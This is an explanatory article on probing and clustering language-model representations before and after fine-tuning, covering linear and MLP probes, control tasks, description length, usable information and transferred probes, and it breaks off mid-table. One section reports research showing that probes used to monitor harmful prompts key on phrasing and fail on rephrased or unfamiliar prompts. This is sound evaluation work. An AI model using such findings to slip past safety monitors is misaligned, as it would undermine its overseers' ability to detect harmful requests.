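# Probing and clustering the representations of fine-tuned language models: what each method can and cannot show

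## What is compared when a model is examined before and after fine-tuning?

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each word is as the continuation of a text or as the filler for a gap in it. Developers first train the model on a very large, general body of text, which they call pre-training. Many then fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower material, such as film reviews with their verdicts or transcripts of telephone calls. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its computations, and usually changes its output too. But the output alone doesn't show what changed inside the model. If a model has become better at judging reviews, fine-tuning may have created a new internal distinction between praise and complaint, or it may only have connected an existing one to the answer.

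Researchers compare the vectors that the model computes between input and output before and after fine-tuning. Some train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the text from the vectors. Others use clustering, which groups the vectors by similarity, and study the groups.

### From a text to a vector

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token and mixes in information from other tokens, so "cold" ends up with one vector in "cold coffee" and another in "a cold performance". The vector at a given layer is the token's representation at that layer. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) write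 the representation of word $i$ at layer $l$ as $h_i^l \in \mathbb{R}^m$, a vector of $m$ numbers.

BERT, the 2018 Google model used in most early work on this subject, has 12 layers and $m = 768$ in its common "base" size. Later open-weight models, which anyone can download, are bigger. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) lists 16 layers and $m = 2{,}048$ for Llama-3.2-1B, 32 and 4,096 for Llama-3-8B, and 42 and 3,584 for Gemma-2-9B. A review of twenty tokens therefore has 640 representations in Llama-3-8B, one per token at each layer. "The model's representation of the review" is undefined until someone picks a layer and a rule for reducing that layer's twenty vectors to one.

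The choice of layer matters because fine-tuning changes some layers more than others. Merchant and colleagues found that in BERT it mainly altered the top few, so the change is likely to be large in a study that examines only the last layer. Most comparisons use the same layer in both models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives this practice some support. It reports that probes for truthfulness worked best at the same layer in the base and chat models of every Llama and Qwen family tested. In Keeman's study, the best layer for reading emotion was 18 in the base version of Llama-3-8B and 32 in the instruction-tuned version. But both probes were practically perfect at those layers, so the difference between the layers means little.

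The rule for getting to one vector is called pooling. For a word that the tokeniser has split, researchers usually average the pieces. For a whole sentence there are three common choices:

- BERT places a special [CLS] token before every input, and one can take the vector of that token.
- In a decoder-only model, the type behind Llama and most chat systems, one can take the last token. *Beyond Generative Decoding* (2026) gives the reason: each position in such a model draws only on itself and what precedes it, so the last one has access to the whole text.
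- In either type one can average over all tokens.

Probing the average of the token vectors instead of a single token's vector sometimes makes little difference. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), sentiment probes did slightly better with the average than with the last token in all three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The choice can matter a good deal in a before-and-after comparison. For *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then probed it for whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. In the upper six layers, accuracy rose by 4.73 percentage points with the [CLS] vector and by only 1.45 with the average. The fine-tuned model's judgment is computed from the [CLS] vector,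 so part of the larger gain may be information that was already in other tokens' vectors and moved into [CLS].

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

In the oldest and simplest form of fine-tuning, every weight may change. To classify sentiment, Mosbach and colleagues added a new, randomly initialised classification layer on top of BERT, fed it the last layer's [CLS] vector, and updated that layer and all of BERT together in one pass through the training data. With models of several billion weights, many researchers instead use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Wang, Lao and colleagues, 2025) applies LoRA to Llama-3 8B and Qwen-3 8B, but only to two of the weight matrices in the attention mechanism,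 the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The representations can still shift throughout the network, because each layer works on the output of the one below.

Fine-tuning changes a model's representations by widely varying amounts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four base models with reasoning models that DeepSeek had made from them by fine-tuning on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model. The cosine between a prompt's vectors before and after fine-tuning, which is 1 when they point the same way, was between 0.79 and 0.96. For the available checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone, it was 0.9998 or higher. Tsatsos sensibly left those checkpoints out of the study, since their representations had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a change.

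### The same reviews through two frozen models

The experimenter runs the same texts through the original model and the fine-tuned one, and records the vectors at the same layer with the same pooling. With 1,000 film reviews and BERT-base, this gives two tables of 1,000 rows and 768 columns, with the reviews in the same order in both. Both models are then frozen, meaning their weights are no longer updated. Training the probe would be a second round of fine-tuning if it also changed the model. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) treats the fine-tuned model at this stage as a black box that produces vectors.

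The inputs to both models have to match token for token. Chat models normally receive a prompt inside a template of special markers that base models never had, so a difference in vectors could come from the markers. For this reason, Tsatsos fed raw text to all models, with no template and no start token.

Now suppose the reviews come from SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews with the labels positive and negative. A researcher who wants to probe for sentiment trains a logistic regression on most of the 1,000 vectors and their labels. It learns one weight for each of the 768 numbers, and the weighted sum decides the label. The researcher then checks it on the reviews held back, and does the whole thing twice, with a fresh probe for each model. (One can also train a single probe on the original model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned one, which is a transferred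 probe and asks something stricter.)

A sentiment probe may well score high before any fine-tuning for sentiment. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports that a small classifier reading the frozen vectors of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was competitive on SST-2 with separate models built for classification. A probe can also test for properties that the fine-tuning didn't teach. Mosbach and colleagues tested the sentiment-tuned BERT for such properties, and in its upper layers the swapped-words probe was less accurate than before fine-tuning, by 4.63 points with [CLS] and 3.24 with averaging.

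Clustering starts from the same texts but forms groups without using the labels. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) ran the SST-2 training sentences through BERT and two related models, before and after fine-tuning on sentiment. At every layer, they sorted the vectors of the individual words into 600 groups by distance. They then used the labels to call a group positive if at least 95% of its words came from positive sentences, negative if at least 95% came from negative sentences, and neutral otherwise. In the original models, every group at every layer was neutral. The words in a group had other things in common, such as being nouns ending in "y" or names connected with television. After fine-tuning, positive and negative groups appeared in the upper layers.

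In one line of work, sentiment could be read from a model that had not been fine-tuned for it, while in the other, the clusters did not reflect sentiment until after such fine-tuning. These results don't strictly conflict, because they come from different models, and one concerns whole texts while the other concerns single words. They do suggest that probing and clustering measure different things.

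### Two methods, or three?

Wang and colleagues describe two usual ways to examine a fine-tuned model's representations. The supervised way is to train a classifier and report its accuracy, and the unsupervised way is to cluster the representations and report the quality of the clusters before and after fine-tuning. They cluster the representations of words like "uh-huh" and "um", and the clusters generally score better after fine-tuning. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) also clusters representations before and after fine-tuning, and reports fewer distinct clusters in the fine-tuned models.

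Wang and colleagues illustrate the two approaches with Mosbach and colleagues, who train classifiers, and with *DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021). The second example doesn't fit the division. DirectProbe forms clusters without training a classifier, but it needs labelled examples as input and allows only one label per cluster. *A Closer Look*, also by Zhou and Srikumar, lists it with the ordinary classifier as one of two "supervised probes". A better division has three families, sorted by the stage at which labels are introduced.

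| Family | Where the labels enter | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | In training the classifier | Accuracy on texts held back from training |
| Label-free clustering | Nowhere, or only to describe finished groups | How compact and separate the groups are, or how well they match labels |
| Label-guided clustering | In forming the groups | How many groups the labels need, and how far apart these lie |

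Label-free clustering of film reviews might group them by length, genre or sentiment, so a grouping by sentiment would be a discovery. DirectProbe always returns groups that are all positive or all negative, because it allows only one label per group, so its informative results are the number of groups and their arrangement. In a label-free study, a higher cluster score means that the groups have become tighter or further apart, but it does not show whether they correspond to anything a person would name.

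Different families of methods can use the same score. The silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, works on any grouping. Wang and colleagues compute it for groups that an algorithm found, while Keeman computes it for groups that labels define in advance. In Keeman's case, a low value means that the labelled groups overlap, but the vectors may still form other groups.

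### Four questions about one property

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from running together four questions about a property such as sentiment.

One thing to compare is whether information is decodable. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calls information decodable when a linear probe can extract it from a frozen model. Other studies allow more flexible probes, so a claim that a property is decodable should always specify the kind of probe. An outside classifier may be able to recover a property even if it is a very minor feature of the vectors.

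A property organises a model's representation space if texts that share it lie close together. Keeman shows that probes can detect a property almost perfectly even when it organises the space only weakly. The study gave models texts expressing eight emotions, some with explicit emotion words and some describing only a situation. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, probes told the emotions apart with an AUROC (a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 1.000 for the first kind of text and 0.988 for the second. Yet the silhouette score, which measures how closely texts cluster by group, was 0.044 when the groups were emotions and 0.117 when they were the two kinds of text. Both values are close to zero, which indicates weak clustering. However, the study used fewer than 200 texts, and Keeman calls this part of the work exploratory.

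Determining whether fine-tuning changed a model's representations requires both the base and fine-tuned models and a choice of what to compare, because the vectors can change while a probe's accuracy stays the same. Tsatsos measured the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one and found that fine-tuning had turned it by 17 to 35 degrees. But a probe trained on the base model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned models performed about as well as before on the main test set, with changes in AUROC between -0.011 and +0.027. The same fine-tuning would therefore count as a considerable change in geometry but almost no change in decodability.

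A probe can find information in a model's vectors that mostly does not reach the model's answers. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight models technical drawings in text form and asked how pairs of elements were related (parallel, tangent and so on). Probes on the models' frozen vectors reached a macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally, of 0.68 to 0.73, while the models' answers about the same pairs reached only 0.03 to 0.34.

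Fine-tuning can change only the last step, in which the model forms its answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how post-training (all the training that follows pre-training) affects information about a text's authorship. Probe results on the text's own tokens changed little. From the middle of the network onward, the two versions of the model differed in the vectors after the text, where the answer takes shape. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on tasks that included SST-2 and estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the output. The layers that changed most were often not those that contributed most. Testing whether a sentiment-tuned model relies on a feature of its vectors therefore requires altering that feature and checking whether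 the model classifies a film review differently.

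## How does a supervised probe work, and what does its accuracy establish?

Since BERT, researchers have changed little about how they train probes but more about how they interpret the results. Between 2019 and 2021, several papers showed that a probe can reach 97% accuracy for reasons that have little to do with the model under study. The papers also proposed remedies, some of which conflict.

### Training and scoring

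Take the 1,000 film reviews again, each reduced to a vector $h_i$ of 768 numbers with a label $y_i$ (1 for positive, 0 for negative). The researcher holds back 200 reviews, say, and fits a logistic regression to the other 800. For each review it computes the probability of a positive label,

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $w$ is a list of 768 weights and $b$ is a single offset. Training searches for the values that minimise

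$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The first part is the cross-entropy. A review whose correct label gets a probability of 0.99 adds almost nothing to the sum, while one whose correct label gets 0.01 adds 4.6. The last term, L2 regularisation, penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with 768 weights and only 800 examples could easily fit chance patterns in those examples, because a flat boundary in so many dimensions can often separate even meaningless labels. When there are more than two labels, as with parts of speech, the probe has a set of weights for each label and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities.

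The researcher has to choose the penalty $\lambda$ without looking at the 200 held-back reviews. Researchers usually do this by cross-validation, in which they split the training reviews into parts, train on all but one, score on the one left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. Zhou and Srikumar did this with penalties from $10^{-7}$ to 1 for each of 21 classifiers. Others keep their software's default. The researcher then scores the probe on the held-back reviews by accuracy or by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive review gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

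Test data can be held back by type instead of at random. For the harmful-request probes described earlier, Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words (killing a Python process, killing a person). Tsatsos kept each type of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterpart in one of eight groups, then trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, which contained a kind of prompt absent from training. A random split would have put near-copies of the test prompts into the training data.

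Tsatsos also picked the layer using only the seven training groups. A researcher who tries 32 layers and reports the best test score has used the test set to choose the layer, so the score will be somewhat too high. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran more than 144,000 linear probing evaluations on vision and language models. They call the best score over all locations an "oracle", because finding it requires the test results. They found that the last layer is often a poor place to probe. In language models, probing at a fixed 60% of the depth recovered on average 86% of the oracle's gain over the last layer, without any search.

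### Linear and non-linear probes

Logistic regression is a linear probe. It assumes that a flat boundary separates the two classes, so a single direction, $w$, is enough to tell them apart. Two vectors that differ only in directions at right angles to $w$ get the same score.

Some properties might not be arranged like that. Suppose a model had one direction for literal praise versus literal complaint and another for sarcasm. A review would be positive if it contained sincere praise or sarcastic complaint, and no flat boundary in those two dimensions puts both on the same side. A small neural network can do it. The usual one has a single hidden layer,

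$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\, g(W_1 h)\big),$$

where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. This kind of probe, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, assumes much less about how the vectors are arranged. It also has far more room to work out the task for itself. For vectors of 1,024 numbers and 45 possible labels, a linear probe has about 46,000 weights, and an MLP with 1,000 hidden units has about 1.07 million.

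### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether high accuracy means that the representation encodes a linguistic property or that the probe has just learned the task. To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, they gave it a task that has nothing to do with language. Every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, drawn once and then fixed. If "coffee" draws the label "verb", it is a verb in every sentence, whatever it is doing there. The only way to succeed is to recognise the word from its vector and remember its label. They then defined

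$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They applied this to part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
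| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real task, the large MLP's tagging accuracy is only a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe's. On the random task it is 21.6 points higher, so the small advantage in tagging could easily come from the MLP's greater capacity. Reducing the MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 barely lowers its tagging accuracy and nearly quadruples its selectivity. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes at the time, did not help. With a dropout rate of 0.4, the large MLP's selectivity was 4.1.

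Even the linear probe gets 71.2% on random labels. ELMo's vectors evidently make it easy to recognise a word, and most words usually appear as one part of speech, so a probe could tag well without using any representation of grammar. But low selectivity shows only that a probe could memorise, not that it did so on the real task. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, Hewitt and Liang measured an accuracy of 92.3% for the MLP and 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. The MLP's selectivity was -0.7. They accepted that the simpler probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure, and that one might then prefer the MLP.

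In their comparison of ELMo's layers, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that words are harder to recognise in the second layer, so the probe can rely less on word identity. Fine-tuning could also make words harder to recognise, and a part-of-speech probe may then lose accuracy even though the model's representation of grammar is intact. A study that compares a model before and after fine-tuning therefore needs to run the control task on both versions.

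Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, criticised control tasks because the ideal solution to one is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language is partly a matter of memory. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity seems to mislead. Its prompting-based method reached 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper's explanation is that random labels do not guarantee that the representation is useless for the control task. I think this is at least partly right, because the vectors carry the identity of the word and the control task needs little else.

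Researchers still use the idea, adapting it to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether patching them (inserting them into another computation) will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among vectors at the same position. The real probes outperform this control by a mean of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect something besides position.

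A simpler control shuffles the training labels across individual examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 models scored between 0.69 and 0.91 on a three-way task with real labels and 0.332 on average with shuffled ones, which is chance. This drop is expected, because labels shuffled example by example contain no rule that carries over to new examples. Even a probe with a large capacity to memorise should fall to chance on held-out data. The result does help to rule out mistakes such as test examples leaking into training. Hewitt and Liang's control is harder to pass because a probe can learn its random labels, since a word such as "coffee" has the same label in the test set as in the training set.

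### Counting bits instead of errors

Accuracy measures how often a trained probe is right, but not how hard it was to reach that accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both at once. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the vectors. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the two share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits at 0.9 and 6.6 bits at 0.01, so a good probe makes the message short. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the total, called the codelength, has to include the bits needed to get it to him.

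One way to do this is the online code. Alice sends a first small block of $n_1$ labels without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both people train the same probe on that block, Alice uses it to send the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on up to the last block:

$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\;\sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i \mid h_i)}.$$

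Here $B_j$ is the $j$-th of $S$ blocks, and $q_{j-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before it. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on up to 100%. The probe saves bits from the second block onward if it can learn the property from a few examples, but only near the end if it needs the whole data set.

The alternative, a variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly:

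$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{w \sim \beta}\Big[\sum_{i} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_w(y_i \mid h_i)}\Big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta \,\Vert\, \alpha).$$

Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution $\alpha$ over the possible weights $w$, and training finds a distribution $\beta$ that fits the labels. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\beta$ has moved from $\alpha$. Weights whose exact values do not matter take few bits to send.

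The effect is clearest in ELMo's lowest layer, whose vectors ignore context. There, an MLP with two hidden layers was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). Judged by accuracy alone, the layer represents the random labels better than parts of speech. The online codelengths were 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. In the next layer, they were 515 and 96. The two codes gave the same ranking of the tasks, and it held for all ten probe configurations tested on the lowest layer, whereas accuracy gave the wrong ranking for eight of them.

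Codelength seems to me clearly better than accuracy for comparing two models on the same labelled texts. But it is a total for one data set, so codelengths from different data sets are not comparable. The researcher also still has to choose what kind of probe Alice and Bob train.

### Can a vector hold more than the text?

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic difficulty. People often describe probing as finding out how much information a representation holds about a property. Information theory has an exact quantity for that, the mutual information between the label $T$ and the representation $R$:

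$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average cross-entropy is never lower than $H(T \mid R)$, and the gap shrinks as the probe's probabilities get closer to the true ones. If the goal is to estimate mutual information, the best probe is therefore the most accurate one available, however complex. This contradicts the advice to prefer simple or selective probes, and it removes the distinction between a probe reading a property and a probe learning the task.

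The argument then turns on probing itself. A model computes $R$ from a sentence $S$ by a fixed procedure, and no such computation can add information about the label, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. This is the data-processing inequality. If the model also gives different sentences different vectors, which is almost certain when vectors can take any real values, then someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from the vectors, and no information has disappeared either. Hence

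$$I(T;R) = I(T;S).$$

BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the text does, and the same holds for any model that meets the condition.

In the standard technical sense of "information", the original and fine-tuned models' vectors for a film review both contain exactly the information about its sentiment that the review contains. Fine-tuning therefore neither adds information about sentiment to the vectors nor erases any.

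The experiments in the same paper show how far practice is from this ideal. Multilingual BERT reduced the uncertainty about English parts of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23, while fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, reduced it to 0.39. But BERT did slightly worse than fastText in six of the eleven languages. In theory this cannot happen, because one could recover the word from BERT's vector and look up its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning such functions from limited data, and conclude that the field should find a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

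A candidate already existed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from encrypted messages. An intercepted message has the same mutual information with the enemy's plans as its decrypted version, but only the decrypted one is any use to a reader without the key. Their theory therefore restricts the reader to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted prediction functions. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any function in the set can achieve,

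$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],$$

and the usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that comes from seeing $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear classifiers, computation can increase usable information, just as decryption does. A language model's layers may increase the usable information about grammar or sentiment in the same way.

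Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, connected this framework to probes. Giving every sentence its own whole number produces a code with the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors, but nobody would study such numbers. They conclude that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information. A probe's cross-entropy on held-out data estimates $H_{\mathcal{V}}$, where $\mathcal{V}$ is the family of probes, and choosing the family amounts to a hypothesis about how the representation encodes the property. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same framework and notes that a strongly non-linear encoding can contain much information in total but little that is usable.

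I find this reply convincing, but it means we can't answer "How much does the model represent about sentiment?" until we specify the set of functions. Linear classifiers are a natural choice for the last layer of a model fine-tuned with a linear classification layer on top, because the classification layer also applies a linear function to that layer's vectors. The choice is much more arbitrary for a middle layer, because later layers apply further non-linear computation to its vectors.

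### Baselines

A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label. If 90% of the film reviews are positive, this baseline is 90% accurate, and a probe with 91% accuracy barely improves on it.

A second baseline is the same kind of network before any training. Its vectors still depend on the input, and a linear probe can find usable information even in random transformations of an input. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's context-free word vectors and ran them through an untrained network. The linear probe reached 96.3% on parts of speech, against 97.2% and 96.6% on the trained layers, so most of that accuracy requires no training on how words combine. Voita and Titov made a similar comparison with another version of ELMo. Accuracy was 95.7% for the random network and 97.8% for the trained one, while the online codelength was 294 kilobits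 for the random network and 192 for the trained one. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) applies the same baseline to larger models, treating a randomly initialised language model as a practical floor for its probes.

Comparison with a classifier that uses only the words of a text has weakened published claims about probes more than any other baseline. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined probes that detect malicious prompts. The probes were support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, trained on the last token's vector in the last layer of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Their accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same data sets as the training prompts. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, scored between 84% and 100% on the same data, mostly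 above 95%.

A word counter's success proves only that the data sets are easy. The probe might still have used something deeper, so the study tested it in three further ways:

- On malicious prompts from new data sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy fell to between 0% and 43%.
- GPT-4o rewrote malicious prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%.
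- On harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, the probes raised false alarms in 40% to 80% of cases.

The rewriting experiment is the strongest evidence because it removes the harm but keeps the phrasing, and the probe still mostly classifies prompts by their phrasing. The collapse on new data sets is harder to interpret. AdvBench and HarmBench contain only malicious prompts, so accuracy on them is the share of prompts the probe flags. A probe that still ranks malicious prompts above harmless ones could have near-zero accuracy if all its scores had shifted downwards. Tsatsos saw such a shift when a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench.

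Changing the layer or classifier did not fix the probes' poor accuracy on unfamiliar data, and neither did instruction tuning. With the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 99.6% on familiar data to 46.7% on AdvBench, and with the instruction-tuned version it fell from 99.5% to 41.7%. Yet when Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of the instruction-tuned models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every data set. The models could evidently tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the probes had learned to detect something easier.

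Probes sometimes outperform text-only classifiers. On XSTest, where alarming words appear in both classes, Tsatsos measured an AUROC of 0.728 for the best text-only classifier and 0.878 to 0.931 for probes on the four base models. On OR-Bench, the text-only classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, an advantage of between 0.029 and 0.200. The size of the advantage also depends on how strong the text-only classifier is. In this study, one that used sequences of three to five characters did better than one that used whole words. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses character sequences for the same purpose.

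Subtracting a baseline's score can itself mislead. Suppose a representation encoded parts of speech only for the rare words whose part of speech depends on context. A probe on it would do worse than one on plain word vectors, and the difference would be negative, although the representation holds exactly what the word vectors lack. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the baseline $B$ to both probes and compare

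$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\, h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\, 0]),$$

where the first probe sees the baseline and the representation side by side, and the second sees the baseline and a row of zeros. By plain subtraction, ELMo's usable information about parts of speech falls from 0.20 bits in its first contextual layer to 0.16 in its second. With the new method it only falls from 0.22 to 0.20. Much of the apparent loss was information that the word vectors already supplied.

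### Variation between runs

Training an MLP starts from random weights, and different starting weights lead to different probes. Zhou and Srikumar trained each of their classifiers ten times to identify the semantic role of a preposition. For one network with two hidden layers, trained on the same BERT-large vectors and labels each time, accuracy ranged from 64.33% to 72.21%. This spread of 7.88 points, given as about 8% in the paper's introduction, was the largest among 21 classifiers and five sets of representations. The accuracy of logistic regression never varied by more than 0.66 points.

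The test set had only 457 examples, so 7.88 points is 36 examples and 0.66 points is three. At an accuracy of 75%, chance in which examples were selected gives a margin of error of about four points either way, far more than logistic regression varied between runs. Even if ten runs of a linear probe give identical results, its accuracy on new text can still be quite uncertain.

Small differences in accuracy between layers are particularly unreliable. With one random seed, Voita and Titov got 97.48% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 97.31% on its second. With another seed, the order reversed, with 97.38% on the first and 97.48% on the second. The codelengths differed clearly between the layers for all five seeds.

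### What high and low scores license

Suppose a linear probe correctly labels the sentiment of 91% of held-out film reviews. Always guessing the most common label would give 55%, a probe on an untrained network 75%, and a good text-only classifier 82%. The researcher can say that sentiment is linearly decodable from that layer for reviews like these, and that it is easier to predict from the layer's vectors than from the words. If the text-only classifier had also reached 91%, only the claim about decodability would hold. Neither result would show that the model uses the decodable information. Given the findings in *False Sense of Security*, the researcher should also limit the claim to similar reviews until the probe has been tested on reviews from other sources.

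A low score establishes less than a high one. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls it weak evidence of absence, since it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point. The information may be in another layer or need a curved boundary, or the probe may have had too few examples to find it. If probes also fail at other layers, with an MLP and with more data, each failure makes it more plausible that the property is absent in any practical sense. Absence never becomes certain, because if the sentiment can be determined from the review, some function of the vectors can almost certainly recover it too.

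## What happens to probe accuracy when a model is fine-tuned?

Researchers can use probes in two ways to compare the vectors that an original model and a fine-tuned one produce for the same texts. They can train a fresh probe on the fine-tuned model's vectors and compare its accuracy with that of the original model's probe. This tests whether the property is still decodable. They can also apply the original probe, with its weights and offset unchanged, to the fine-tuned model's vectors. This transferred probe tests whether the property is still encoded in the same place. The early studies of BERT used fresh probes. Much of the recent work uses transferred probes, because developers who monitor a model with a probe would like to keep the probe when they update the model.

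### How the two designs can disagree

Suppose the vector of a film review had only two numbers, and the original model put every positive review at (2, 0) and every negative one at (−2, 0). A probe trained there could have weights $w = (1, 0)$ and offset $b = 0$, so that a review's score is simply its first number and any score above zero means "positive". Three kinds of fine-tuning could then have the following effects, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews:

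| Change to the vectors | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Fresh probe, accuracy | Transferred probe, accuracy | Transferred probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Uniform shift | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 100% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Sideways spread | (2, 3) | (−2, −3) | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

After the quarter turn, the reviews are as easy to separate as before, so a new probe works perfectly. The old probe is useless because the reviews now differ only in the second number, to which it gives no weight. After the uniform shift, the old probe still scores every positive review higher than every negative one, but all the scores are now above its threshold. Its accuracy collapses, and a researcher who reported only accuracy would miss that a new threshold could restore it. The sideways spread turns the line between the two groups by 56 degrees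 without changing any of the old probe's scores.

The reverse case, in which the old probe works and a fresh one fails, should be rare. Training on the new vectors could produce the same linear classifier as the old probe, so with enough training examples a fresh linear probe should do at least as well. It may do worse if there are few examples or if the test texts come from another source. Tsatsos trained probes on the 450 prompts of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench. On the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the old probe had an AUROC of about 0.763 and the fresh one 0.735.

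### Fresh probes on BERT and its relatives

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base separately on three tasks: MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and dependency parsing (finding the word on which each word grammatically depends). They then trained small neural networks on the frozen vectors to predict eight linguistic properties. Their measure was F1, which balances missed labels against wrongly assigned ones. Five of the properties show the range of results:

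| Property | F1 in original BERT | Change after MNLI | Change after SQuAD | Change after parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
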